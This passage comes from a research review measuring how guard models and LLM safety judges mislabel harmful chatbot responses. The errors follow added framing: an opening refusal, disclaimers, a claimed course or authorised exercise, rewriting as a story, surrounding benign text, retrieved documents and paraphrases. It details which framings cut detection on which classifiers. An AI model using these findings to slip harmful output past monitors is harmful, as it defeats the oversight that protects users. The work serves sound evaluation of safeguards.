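In each of the three families with two model sizes, the smaller model is usually more sensitive. The average gap across the table's six combinations of test set and position is 6.27 percentage points for GuardReasoner, 7.46 for Llama Guard 3 and 7.00 for Qwen3Guard. The smaller model had the higher rate in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The exceptions are GuardReasoner at the end of WildGuardTest responses, where the two sizes are nearly equal, and Llama Guard 3 at the start of Aegis2 Test responses. On BeaverTails, the smaller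 model did worse in all nine comparisons.

Qwen3Guard 0.6B catches fewer harmful responses than the 8-billion-parameter version on all three sets, and when a refusal is added, it also misses more of those it had caught than the larger model does. On WildGuardTest with an opening refusal, it misses about 32% of harmful responses in total, compared with about 25% for the larger model.

Size explains much less of the differences in sensitivity between families. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, is far more sensitive than Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, with 4 billion. There are also few comparisons within families, and each jumps from 1 billion parameters or fewer to 8 billion. Feng and colleagues did not include the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which would have shown whether sensitivity falls gradually as size increases.

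The finding still matters in practice. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Alibaba offers three sizes to suit different deployments and resource constraints. A company with little computing power will tend to choose the smallest and is less likely to be able to run a second check that could catch what the small guard misses.

### Harm verdicts and refusal labels

These flips may happen because the guard mistakes the whole response for a refusal and, since refusals are normally safe, labels it unharmful. Five of the guards label refusals separately, which makes this testable. If this fully explained the flips, every flip of the harm verdict would come with a flip of the refusal label from "compliance" to "refusal".

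Feng and colleagues paired each of 282 harmful WildGuardTest responses with each of three opening refusal cues, giving 846 trials per guard. They counted both kinds of flip in these trials.

| Guard model | Trials where the harm verdict flipped | Trials where the refusal label flipped | Harm flips that came with a refusal-label flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 26.45% | 33.33% | 61.6% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 13.52% | 17.51% | 65.5% |
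| GuardReasoner 8B | 9.94% | 9.57% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 6.97% | 10.71% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3.07% | 9.94% | 18.6% |

For every guard, the refusal label was more likely to flip in trials where the harm verdict also flipped. With GuardReasoner 8B, for example, the refusal label flipped in 9.57% of all trials but in 41.6% of those where the harm verdict flipped.

However, more than a third of WildGuard's harm flips, and more than four fifths of Qwen3Guard 8B's, happened without a new refusal label. Mistaking the response for a refusal therefore can't explain all the flips. A refusal cue can make a guard stop labeling a response as harmful even when the guard still classifies it as compliance.

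The last column probably understates the link somewhat, because a guard that already labelled the original response a refusal cannot flip to that label when a cue is added. Qwen3Guard 8B labelled about 17% of the unedited compliant responses in WildGuardTest as refusals, and WildGuard labelled about 11% as refusals. Some of the harm flips without a refusal-label flip may involve responses mislabelled in this way. The figure for Qwen3Guard 8B is also the least certain, because the guard's harm verdict flipped in only about 26 trials.

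Qwen3Guard 8B's refusal label, which marks whether the chatbot refused, also often flipped without a change in the harm verdict. The refusal label flipped about three times as often as the harm verdict, and only about 6% of the refusal-label flips came with a harm flip.

A flipped refusal label is itself an error, because WildGuardTest's annotation rules count declining and then complying as compliance. After an early version of WildGuard made mistakes on such responses, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write extra training examples, many of which comply while adding caveats or warnings. Even so, at least one of the three cues flipped WildGuard's refusal label on 51.52% of the harmful responses. Measuring refusals with WildGuard would therefore overstate the refusal rate of a chatbot that often declines and then complies.

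Because the connection is loose, sending a second classifier every response that the guard labels both unharmful and a refusal would catch only some of the flipped responses. For WildGuard, this check would miss many of the 38.4% of harm flips where the refusal label did not change.

### Inserted refusals and natural ones

All of these rates come from responses in which the chatbot complied and Feng and colleagues then added a refusal that contradicts the text around it. Chatbots also produce mixed responses on their own, but when a chatbot declines and then continues, its response may differ from the edited ones, for instance by leaving out details or giving a reason for changing course. Natural examples might be easier or harder for guards to judge, and the insertion tests cannot show which.

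The experiments measure the effect of adding one sentence well, because the request and the harmful text are the same in both versions. The rates do not estimate how much harmful content gets past these guards in a live product, because that also depends on how often chatbots combine refusal with compliance, which the experiments do not measure.

Each test item is one request and one response, so the results don't show the effect of a refusal that appears several turns before the harmful content. Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects, but all three test sets are mainly or entirely in English, so its sensitivity to refusals in the other languages is unknown.

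Many products screen the user's request as well as the response. Adding a refusal to the response does not change the request, so a guard that classifies the request as harmful can still block the exchange, even when the refusal makes it classify the response as safe. This protection is weakest when the request looks innocent, which is also when a product depends most on classifying the response correctly.

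## Adding disclaimers, moral commentary or a stated purpose

A refusal contradicts the harmful text it is attached to, so a classifier might understandably be uncertain about the combination. Warnings, moral reflections and claims of a teaching purpose do not contradict the harmful text, and chatbots often attach them to ordinary answers. Zhou and colleagues made such additions one at a time to otherwise unchanged responses, so their results can show which ones affect which classifiers.

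The 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals come from recorded attacks on four chat models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. GPT-4o-mini ran with two prompts, a general one and a shorter one in the style of StrongREJECT, a benchmark for grading answers to forbidden requests. The experiment cost less than $10 in API fees, so other groups could easily repeat it on their own responses.

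The table gives flip rates in percent. The first six frames were added to harmful responses to make them sound safe, and the next three were added to refusals to make them sound dangerous. The last row is each classifier's noise floor.

| Frame | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, short prompt | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
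| Opening disclaimer | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Opening ethical reflection | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Imitation of private reasoning | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Closing moral warning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claimed course setting | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| Opening refusal, then a hypothetical | 19.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
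| Closing lecture | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Opening that names dangerous topics | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Opening that announces the information | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Noise floor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Most of these numbers are close to zero. After the correction for testing nine frames on each classifier, only two frames significantly increased the number of harmful responses a classifier let through. The refusal did so on both GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, and the claimed course did so only on Llama Guard 4.

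The table omits the keyword baseline, whose verdicts flipped 0.0% of the time on eight frames and 100% on the other. After a line announcing the requested information was added at the start, the baseline labelled as harmful all 287 refusals it had previously judged correctly. That would make sense if it looked for apologies only in the opening words. But then adding a refusal to the start of a harmful response should also have flipped its verdicts, and the reported rate for that frame is 0.0%, so the baseline's figures are best ignored.

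### Warnings and moral commentary

The disclaimer in this experiment condemns the acts described, warns that they are illegal and presents the text as educational. It flipped about eight of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct verdicts and about six of Llama Guard 4's 277. The highest flip rate among the other classifiers was DeepSeek-Chat's 1.7%, well below the rate at which that model's own verdicts disagree with each other. On this evidence, an ordinary warning at the top of a harmful response does little to get it past a classifier.

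An opening paragraph of ethical reflection had more effect, and the direction depended on the classifier. Llama Guard 4 changed ten verdicts from harmful to unharmful and one the other way. The corresponding counts were eight and one for Qwen-Plus, and 14 and five for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat shifted in the opposite direction, changing six and five verdicts respectively to harmful and none to unharmful. None of these splits is significant after correction, but the mixed directions suggest that moral language doesn't make classifiers more lenient in general, even if it does for some.

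A block of text imitating a model's private reasoning about safety had a smaller effect, flipping 2.4% of correct verdicts on GPT-4o-mini and 1.8% on Llama Guard 4. Averaged over all the tone-only frames, including the lecture on refusals, the rates were 2.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4. Each average is four to five times that model's noise floor. No other LLM judge or guard exceeded 0.6%. The frames that add a claim averaged 6.2% on GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% on Llama Guard 4.

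There is some comparable evidence for other guards. Feng and colleagues used a remark about safety considerations as a control, which is close to a very mild warning. Across their nine guards, it flipped between 0.71% and 4.61% of verdicts, almost the same range as the neutral fact about France (0.71% to 4.96%). The safety remark flipped more verdicts than the fact about France on four guards, the same number on three and fewer on two. The clearest differences were in the Qwen3Guard family, where the remark flipped 13 of the smallest model's verdicts and the neutral fact flipped 5. WildGuard, which a plain refusal easily misleads, changed its verdict on only two responses.

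Apologies and moral commentary might mislead a classifier for similar reasons. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tests whether LLM judges react to features unrelated to safety. It includes apologies because chatbots usually apologise when they refuse, so apologies correlate strongly with safe responses. It includes citations because safe answers about misinformation often cite sources. Ethical hedging probably correlates with safe responses too, but less strongly than apologies do, because chatbots also hedge when they answer. This weaker correlation would fit the small effects here, but the experiment can't confirm that explanation.

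### A claimed course or authorised exercise

The frame that most affected Llama Guard 4 presented the material as intended for a university course and an authorised training exercise. It changed 34 verdicts from harmful to unharmful and one from unharmful to harmful, which raised the number of harmful responses the guard missed from 23 of 300 (7.7%) to 56 (18.7%). The same frame changed about three of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts.

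The disclaimer also calls the text educational, but it flipped only 2.2% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts. A general statement of good purpose therefore seems to affect this guard much less than a specific, authorised setting. Zhou and colleagues did not test the course and the authorised exercise separately, so either could account for most of the effect.

Some guard developers tell their models that purpose matters. *BingoGuard* (2025), which describes a moderation tool that grades severity, gives a rubric whose first dimension is whether the response is educational or malicious. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes the predecessor of the guard in the opening comparison, includes an example policy that lists authorised penetration testing (attacking a computer system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses) as harmless. Both rules are reasonable, because the same explanation of an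 attack can belong in a security lesson. But they also give a guard a reason to treat a claimed setting as evidence, even though the claim may be worthless as evidence. Neither guard was part of this experiment.

Meta's published categories for Llama Guard 4 contain no exemption of this kind, so the guard probably picked up its sensitivity in training. Llama Guard 4 is the only classifier that the course frame clearly misled, but the comparison is not quite fair. The other models had instructions to look past tone, whereas Llama Guard 4 had only its standard categories, so its 12.3% may reflect the missing instruction as much as the model.

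### A refusal that turns into a hypothetical

An instruction is not always enough, though. The general prompt also warned GPT-4o-mini that a response can refuse first and still be unsafe, but the refusal frame made 58 of its 291 correct verdicts wrong and corrected only two. The share of harmful responses it missed rose from 3.0% to 21.7%.

The refusal doubled Llama Guard 4's misses from 23 to 46 and corrected none of its earlier ones. The 8.3% is close to the result from the single-sentence tests, where the flat refusal made its predecessor, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, miss about 10% of the responses it had caught. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ.

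Zhou and colleagues did not test the refusal without the hypothetical, so it is unknown whether a refusal alone would flip GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, as it did with other guards in the single-sentence tests. A hypothetical frame alone might also flip them.

### Frames that made classifiers stricter

Adding a closing moral warning did not turn any classifier's correct verdict into a wrong one. It led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 of the 23 harmful responses it had missed, which raised its recall from 92.3% to 97.7%. This is one of the strongest effects in the experiment and remains significant after statistical correction, but it is the opposite of what the warning was written to produce. With the warning, GPT-4o-mini also caught seven responses it had missed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat caught five each.

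The most likely reason is that the warning calls the preceding text dangerous, and a classifier that relies on that description will label the response harmful. The opening disclaimer also calls the acts illegal, but it comes before any other text, and it slightly raised the number of misses on Llama Guard 4.

Position could also be part of the explanation, because the moral warning is the only frame placed after a harmful response instead of before it. It is unlikely to be all of it, since refusals at the end misled the Llama Guard 3 models most easily. Nobody has tested this by moving the same warning from the end to the start.

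Claude Haiku 4.5 became stricter with all six frames. Each frame changed five to ten of its verdicts from unharmful to harmful, and only one verdict across all six tests changed the other way. Only the disclaimer and the imitation reasoning had a significant effect after correction. Still, this is the pattern one would hope for from a classifier that treats a suspicious preamble as a warning sign.

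Stricter verdicts aren't always better. *Know Thy Judge* (2025), which studies how restyling responses affects safety judges, reports that one style raised a Llama Guard model's false positive rate by 0.06. If a moral warning makes a classifier more likely to flag a response, the classifier might also flag harmless answers that end with one, such as a page of medical information. This experiment can't show whether that happens, because all its safe responses are refusals.

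### Which responses flipped

The flips are spread very unevenly across the benchmark's ten harm categories. The table shows the largest effect on each of the two sensitive classifiers and gives the number of flips out of the responses that the classifier had labelled correctly.

| Harm category | GPT-4o-mini, refusal frame | Llama Guard 4, course frame |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 13 of 28 (46%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
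| Sexual or adult content | 15 of 34 (44%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Physical harm | 10 of 34 (29%) | 1 of 32 (3%) |
| Privacy | 7 of 40 (18%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Fraud and deception | 6 of 39 (15%) | 1 of 39 (3%) |
| Expert advice | 3 of 24 (12%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| Economic harm | 2 of 33 (6%) | 5 of 33 (15%) |
| Government decision-making | 2 of 40 (5%) | 1 of 40 (2%) |
| Malware and hacking | 0 of 17 | 0 of 15 |
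| Harassment and discrimination | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that both classifiers are most reliable when the harmful content looks like code and least reliable when it is prose, where a framing sentence blends in. This would explain why neither classifier flipped on any malware response, but the samples are small. If Llama Guard 4 flipped on malware at its overall rate of 12.3%, there would still be about a 14% chance of seeing no flips in 15 responses. For GPT-4o-mini, no flips in 17 responses is less likely to be luck (about 2%), although malware stands out partly because it had the lowest rate of ten categories.

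Whether a response looks like code also doesn't explain the large variation among categories that are mostly prose. Llama Guard 4 flipped on 35% of privacy responses but 3% of fraud responses. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 44% of sexual content responses but 5% of responses about government decision-making.

Another possibility is that frames flip a classifier's most borderline verdicts. The breakdown by source model gives this some support. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 27 of 70 responses from Vicuna (39%) and 19 of 72 from Llama-2 (26%), but on 8% of those from each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Vicuna and Llama-2 also wrote eight of the nine harmful responses that GPT-4o-mini had missed before any frame was added. If their responses are vaguer or less complete, they would be more borderline for a judge that looks for usable detail, and a refusal could more easily change its verdict.

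Disinformation also fits this account on Llama Guard 4. Before the course frame was added, the guard caught 18 of these responses and GPT-4o-mini caught 28, so the category holds at least 10 of the guard's 23 misses. Privacy doesn't fit, because the guard caught 40 of those responses, as many as GPT-4o-mini did, and then missed 14 of them under the course frame. The guard's flip rate is also similar across the four source models, at 10% to 15%. Believability doesn't seem to explain the privacy flips either, because a security course is at least as believable a setting for malware questions, where the guard never flipped, as for questions about other people's data.

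Expert advice, where the MLCommons rules would let a disclaimer change the verdict, accounts for only 3 of Llama Guard 4's 34 flips.

### Scoring the same response again

Zhou and colleagues scored the edited responses three times to check whether a frame only made a classifier's verdicts inconsistent. If it did, running the classifier several times and taking the majority verdict would remove most of the errors.

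Repeating the run would remove almost none of Llama Guard 4's flipped verdicts. Its three verdicts on an edited response disagreed in only 0.33% of cases. With the course frame, 11.9% flipped on all three runs, compared with 12.3% on a single run. With the refusal frame, 7.9% flipped on all three runs, compared with 8.3% on a single run.

GPT-4o-mini is less consistent, but most of its errors persist too. The refusal frame had a flip rate of 19.9% on one run and 14.4% when counting only flips that occurred on all three. For the ethical reflection, the rate was 4.8% on one run, 4.5% by majority vote and 3.1% on all three. Running each judgement three times would triple a developer's costs and fix very little.

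### The guard that hardly moved

On harmful responses, no frame flipped more than 0.3% of gpt-oss-safeguard's correct verdicts, or about one in 300. Its highest flip rate in the table, 1.2% when the lecture was added to refusals, is below its noise floor of 1.5%. One flip in 300 is compatible with a true rate of almost 2%, so gpt-oss-safeguard may not be completely immune, but the result rules out error rates close to Llama Guard 4's.

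Reasoning may help gpt-oss-safeguard stay steady without being necessary or enough on its own. The guard could use up to 4,000 tokens to reason before answering, while the LLM judges had room for 16 tokens of output, enough for two one-word answers. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly as steady under the 16-token limit, and both GuardReasoner models write an analysis and still lost more than a fifth of their correct detections to opening refusals.

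The written policy can't be the whole reason either, since GPT-4o-mini was prompted with the same text and failed on the refusal frame. But the policy does limit how far the result generalizes, because it instructed gpt-oss-safeguard to judge content and disregard tone. A company's own policy may well exempt education, as Artificial Analysis's did for users' messages, and a guard that follows such a policy faithfully would have to decide whether a claimed course qualifies. No result here shows how gpt-oss-safeguard would handle that.

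A steady classifier can also be inaccurate. It can misjudge a response and keep the same verdict whatever anyone adds, and the flip rate misses such errors because it counts only verdicts that started out correct. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a rival guard, reports F1 scores for gpt-oss-safeguard between 71.5 and 90.8 on sets of unedited responses, with an average of 81.8. These scores are respectable and roughly level with those of guards that are misled much more easily by frames.

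### Refusals made to sound dangerous

The reverse test measured whether adding a lecture, a mention of dangerous topics or an announcement of the requested information makes classifiers label a harmless refusal as harmful. This rarely happened. Two classifiers reached the highest flip rate for any LLM judge or guard, 2.3%. GPT-4o-mini with the short prompt flipped six refusals to harmful when the lecture followed them, and Qwen-Plus had a similar result with the announcement. Neither result is significant after correction. Llama Guard 4 was the guard most easily misled about harmful responses by a claim that they were for a course, but it flipped none of the refusals that opened with the announcement.

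Several frames had the opposite effect here too. The lecture changed nine of Qwen-Plus's verdicts on refusals from harmful to unharmful and none the other way, a significant difference. The opening that names dangerous topics changed seven of Llama Guard 4's verdicts to unharmful and one to harmful. It changed 12 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to unharmful and 4 to harmful when that model used the short prompt.

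Zhou and colleagues count these flips as corrections because the benchmark labels the responses as refusals. Some may be new errors, since human annotators found usable harmful content in ten responses with that label. Responses labelled as refusals that a classifier first judged harmful are good candidates for the same labelling mistake. If the classifier was right the first time, adding the lecture changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. The 100 flips that people checked include none of these cases, so finding out would require new labels.

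Wrongly flagging a refusal does little harm in a live filter, because the user was going to receive a refusal anyway. In a safety test, however, the flagged refusal counts as a successful attack, which makes the chatbot look more dangerous than it is. Rates of 1% or 2% are small next to those of the lenient errors, but they matter for a chatbot that almost always refuses, because a handful of false alarms could make up most of its reported failures.

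### Older responses and smaller judges

The four chat models that wrote the responses are two generations old, and about 60% of the responses stop mid-sentence because they reached a length limit. The original and edited versions are cut at the same point, so the cut can't cause a flip by itself. It may still matter for frames added at the end, since a classifier would seldom see a closing warning after a half-finished sentence in practice.

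The harmful responses are also easy to detect. A classifier had already labelled them as successful attacks, and Llama Guard 4 and GPT-4o-mini caught 92% and 97% of them, respectively, before any edit. On WildGuardTest, the guards that Feng and colleagues tested caught between 62% and 81%. If frames mostly change verdicts that were already close, flip rates could be higher on a harder set.

Zhou and colleagues chose LLM judges from the small or middle tier of each company's range because of cost and rate limits, and did not test any frontier model. A larger model might well be steadier, but the small ones ranged from 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 19.9% for GPT-4o-mini on the same refusal, so it is hard to predict how any untested model would behave.

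Several classifiers that researchers use for safety tests are also missing, including JailbreakBench's judge, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and the fine-tuned classifiers from HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The short prompt on GPT-4o-mini doesn't test StrongREJECT's classifier, because it only gives a general chat model instructions in the same style. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes HarmBench's classifier as a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B that reads a description of the harmful behaviour together with the response, much as Llama Guard 4 does.

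Zhou and colleagues wrote nine sentences by hand, a small sample of what a chatbot might say around an answer. They didn't vary the length of the sentences or the position of each one, and they used the same wording whatever the subject of the response. A real chatbot would tailor its warning or stated purpose to the question, and a claimed setting that suits the request might be more convincing than one generic course attached to everything from phishing to disinformation.

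## Rewriting a response as a story, a news item or a paraphrase

Adding a sentence to a response leaves the harmful text unchanged. When a chatbot answers in the form of a story, however, the narrative runs through every sentence and can't be removed separately. Researchers can imitate this by having a language model rewrite a plain response in another style. Because rewriting changes the harmful text, people have to label the new versions as well.

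### One hundred responses in three styles

The main experiment on stories comes from Dynamo AI's *Know Thy Judge*, which tested four classifiers: WildGuard, ShieldGemma (9B), Llama Guard 3 (8B) and HarmBench's classifier. It used 100 responses from JailbreakBench's collection for comparing judges. A majority of three annotators had labeled 50 of them harmful and 50 safe.

Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter language model, then rewrote each response as a bulleted list, as a formal news item and as a story. Its instructions were to change only the style and keep the original's information and keywords. A human annotator who had not seen the original labels judged the new versions and agreed with those labels on every list, every story and 99% of the news items.

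The table converts the published error rates into counts of misses out of 50 harmful responses and false alarms out of 50 safe ones.

| Classifier | Misses: original | Misses: list | Misses: news | Misses: story | False alarms: original | False alarms: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
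| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Rewriting responses as lists barely changed the classifiers' miss rates. The news style doubled the misses of HarmBench's classifier and didn't change those of the others. Stories raised the false negative rate (FNR) by 0.24 for HarmBench's classifier, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.10 for WildGuard. (The text of *Know Thy Judge* gives WildGuard's increase as 0.12, but according to its table that is the FNR after the rewrite.) Llama Guard 3 missed two of the original harmful responses and one of the story versions.

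ShieldGemma lost the largest share of its correct detections, at least 10 of 25 (40%), compared with at least 12 of 44 (27%) for HarmBench's classifier and at least 5 of 49 (10%) for WildGuard. The actual losses could be higher, because a classifier may also have caught some stories whose originals it had missed.

### What fifty harmful responses can show

An increase of 0.24 means 12 more responses, and an increase of 0.10 means five more. The published figures are totals, so they don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction, but they limit the possible results of a McNemar test.

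HarmBench's classifier missed six harmful responses in their original form. If it also missed all six as stories, then 12 verdicts changed from harmful to unharmful and none changed the other way, which gives p = 0.0005. In the least favourable case, it caught all six as stories but missed 18 others, which gives p = 0.023. The shift is therefore unlikely to be chance. But the experiment makes 12 comparisons (four classifiers and three styles), and only the lower p-value would remain significant after correcting for that many.

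For ShieldGemma, p could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.15. It is below 0.05 as long as five or fewer verdicts changed in the opposite direction.

WildGuard's result is weaker. Even if five verdicts moved to unharmful and none moved back, p is 0.0625, and if WildGuard caught the story version of the one response it had originally missed, p is 0.125. A real effect of this size is quite possible, but the sample was too small to confirm it. JailbreakBench's collection contains 110 harmful responses, and a rise of 10 percentage points across all of them would have been 11 responses, with a best-case p of 0.001. The Dynamo AI team left out 60 of them to get an even split between harmful and safe responses, which wasn't necessary for measuring the FNR.

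The same reasoning applies to the news style. Six extra misses by HarmBench's classifier give p = 0.031 at best, before any correction.

### Fewer false alarms as well

The three classifiers that missed more harmful stories also raised fewer false alarms. HarmBench's classifier labelled 55 of the 100 original responses harmful, but 39 of the stories. ShieldGemma's count fell from 30 to 17 and WildGuard's from 55 to 47, while Llama Guard 3's rose slightly, from 54 to 58.

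This suggests that the story style made these three classifiers more lenient about everything, not only about harmful content that the plot obscured. Accuracy therefore hides much of the effect. The number of harmful responses WildGuard missed rose from one to six, but its accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% because it also raised three fewer false alarms. A developer who compared accuracy alone would probably see nothing to worry about.

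### Whether the stories were still as harmful

The human labels are the main reason to treat the extra misses as errors, because they are good evidence that the stories were still harmful. But yes-or-no labels don't measure how harmful a story was compared with the original, since a rewrite could lose half its practical detail and still be labeled harmful.

*Know Thy Judge* prints one example of a harmful response rewritten as a story, and a classifier whose policy requires usable detail could defensibly label both the original and the story unharmful. The original names two broad methods for infiltrating a government agency and explains each in a sentence or two before stopping mid-word. The story keeps both methods and adds a lot of menacing atmosphere. It illustrates one method with a short scene and describes the other with more imagery than explanation. Neither version would teach a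 reader much. The annotators called the original harmful, which is reasonable because it complies with a terrorist's request.

If many of the 50 responses were this thin, some of the story misses may reflect a difference over the definition of harm. This can't explain all of them, since the same classifiers caught most of the originals, which were just as thin.

Mistral Nemo also rewrote each response only once in each style. Another model, or another attempt by the same one, might have produced stories that were easier or harder to classify correctly. The printed example is an ornate story, and a plainer one might have had less effect.

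### Surrounding a response with harmless text

In a separate test, the Dynamo AI team left the responses unaltered and added harmless text either after them or both before and after. The table gives the number of misses out of 50.

| Classifier | Original | Text after | Text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 14 | 45 |
| WildGuard 7B | 1 | 50 | 50 |
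| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 4 | 14 |

WildGuard's false negative rate rose from 0.02 to 1.00. It also labelled all 50 safe responses unharmful, so its verdict no longer distinguished harmful responses from safe ones. Atla Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for general evaluation, missed three harmful responses without the surrounding text and 21 with it.

*Know Thy Judge* correctly calls the added text benign, but it isn't neutral. It declines the request and then comments at length on safety and ethical boundaries, making the response several times longer. The refusal, the moral commentary or the extra length could be responsible for the result. Feng and colleagues had already found that a single refusal sentence at the end of a response could eliminate a large part of WildGuard's detections.

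Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested length separately from wording in *LongGuard* by placing harmful and safe items inside passages of English Wikipedia. They removed any passage that a set of guard models flagged as unsafe, then built texts of about 250 to 32,000 words. Thirteen guard models judged the texts, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. On average, they caught 76% of the harmful items at the shortest length and 25% at the longest.

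To test whether length itself was the problem, Chen and colleagues also filled the same lengths with repeated copies of the harmful item. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss comes from dilution, where the harmful part makes up a smaller share of the guard's input.

Some of the results bear directly on the collapse of WildGuard:

| Guard model | Recall at 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
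|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 15% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88% | 78% | 63% | 45% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |

The responses in JailbreakBench average about 100 words, and the Dynamo AI team added about 340 words after them. Even with text on both sides, the total is under 600 words. WildGuard still caught 76% of harmful items in 1,000 words of Wikipedia text, so a few hundred neutral words would be very unlikely to make it miss all 50. The wording of the added text explains the misses much better than its length does.

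The results for Llama Guard 3 also suggest that length was not the main cause in the Dynamo AI test. At 1,000 words, neutral padding hurt Llama Guard 3 far more than it hurt WildGuard, but Llama Guard 3 handled the refusal and moral commentary far better. If length were the main cause, it should have done worse than WildGuard in the Dynamo AI test.

The comparison is only approximate. Chen and colleagues pooled users' requests with chatbots' responses, took their items from 17 test sets and varied the position of the harmful part. WildGuard's figures beyond 1,000 words also include outputs that were not valid verdicts, which were scored as errors. At 32,000 words, about 40% of its outputs were invalid.

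For Llama Guard 3, though, dilution could explain much of the rise from two misses to 14. When the Dynamo AI team lengthened the closing text to at least 8,000 characters, the FNR of HarmBench's classifier reached 0.94. But the longer text also contained far more moral commentary, so this test doesn't separate the effect of dilution from that of the commentary.

ShieldGemma's results have no simple explanation. It caught 11 more harmful responses when text was added after the response, but missed 20 more when text was added both before and after. The improvement resembles the effect of a closing moral warning on Llama Guard 4 in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

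The position of neutral text matters too. The guards that Chen and colleagues tested caught harmful content in responses most often when it came at the beginning. This may partly explain why both ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 did worse once the added text also came before the response.

Ordinary products can dilute a harmful passage unintentionally. For example, a long report with one dangerous paragraph has the same structure as these tests. Recall also fell by 33 to 41 points when Chen and colleagues replaced the English Wikipedia passages with real conversations, computer code or Chinese text, so the loss doesn't depend on encyclopaedia text.

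### Extra documents in the request

A classifier can also receive harmless text as part of the user's request. Many products look up documents relevant to a question and add them to it before the chatbot answers (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). In *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers' verdicts on the same response with and without five Wikipedia documents added to the question. They tested three versions of Llama Guard and OpenAI's two general gpt-oss models (not gpt-oss-safeguard) on about 54,000 responses from eight chat models.

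The verdict changed in 5% to 15% of cases, with an average of 8.4%. One document produced most of the effect. For gpt-oss-20B, the least steady of the five, the rate was 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight.

These figures are not comparable with the flip rates for edited responses. The responses had no human labels, so the figures include every change of verdict, in either direction and whether or not the first verdict was correct. The added documents might have made the classifiers more lenient, stricter or merely less stable. The experiment does show that a verdict on a response can depend on text outside the response.

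Documents on the topic of the question changed more verdicts than random documents did for four of the five classifiers, by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that related text did slightly less damage than unrelated text. The results don't conflict, because the first counts all changes of verdict and theirs counts only missed harm. Related text could make a classifier more likely to flag responses as harmful, so that it misses less harm, and still change more of its verdicts.

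### Paraphrases in ordinary language

Paraphrasing a response may change only a few words, a much smaller change than rewriting it as a story. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured how much paraphrasing affects the judgments of the small and large versions of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1. The paper aimed to train guards to judge paraphrases consistently, and it took these measurements before that training.

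Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, responded to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. It then rephrased each response several ways and kept the paraphrases it rated as equivalent in meaning. The guard models gave each version a safety score from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.5 counted as unsafe.

Pinneri and Louizos define the label flip rate as the share of original responses with at least one paraphrase whose score is on the other side of 0.5 from the original's. They report it separately for originals that the guard scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or lower), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 or higher). They also repeated the test with paraphrases written in Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama or pirate talk. The table gives the rates in percent.

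| Guard model | Plain: confidently unsafe | Plain: ambiguous | Plain: confidently safe | Showy: confidently unsafe | Showy: confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.3 | 58.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.8 | 84.9 | 13.3 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.8 | 27.3 | 49.4 |
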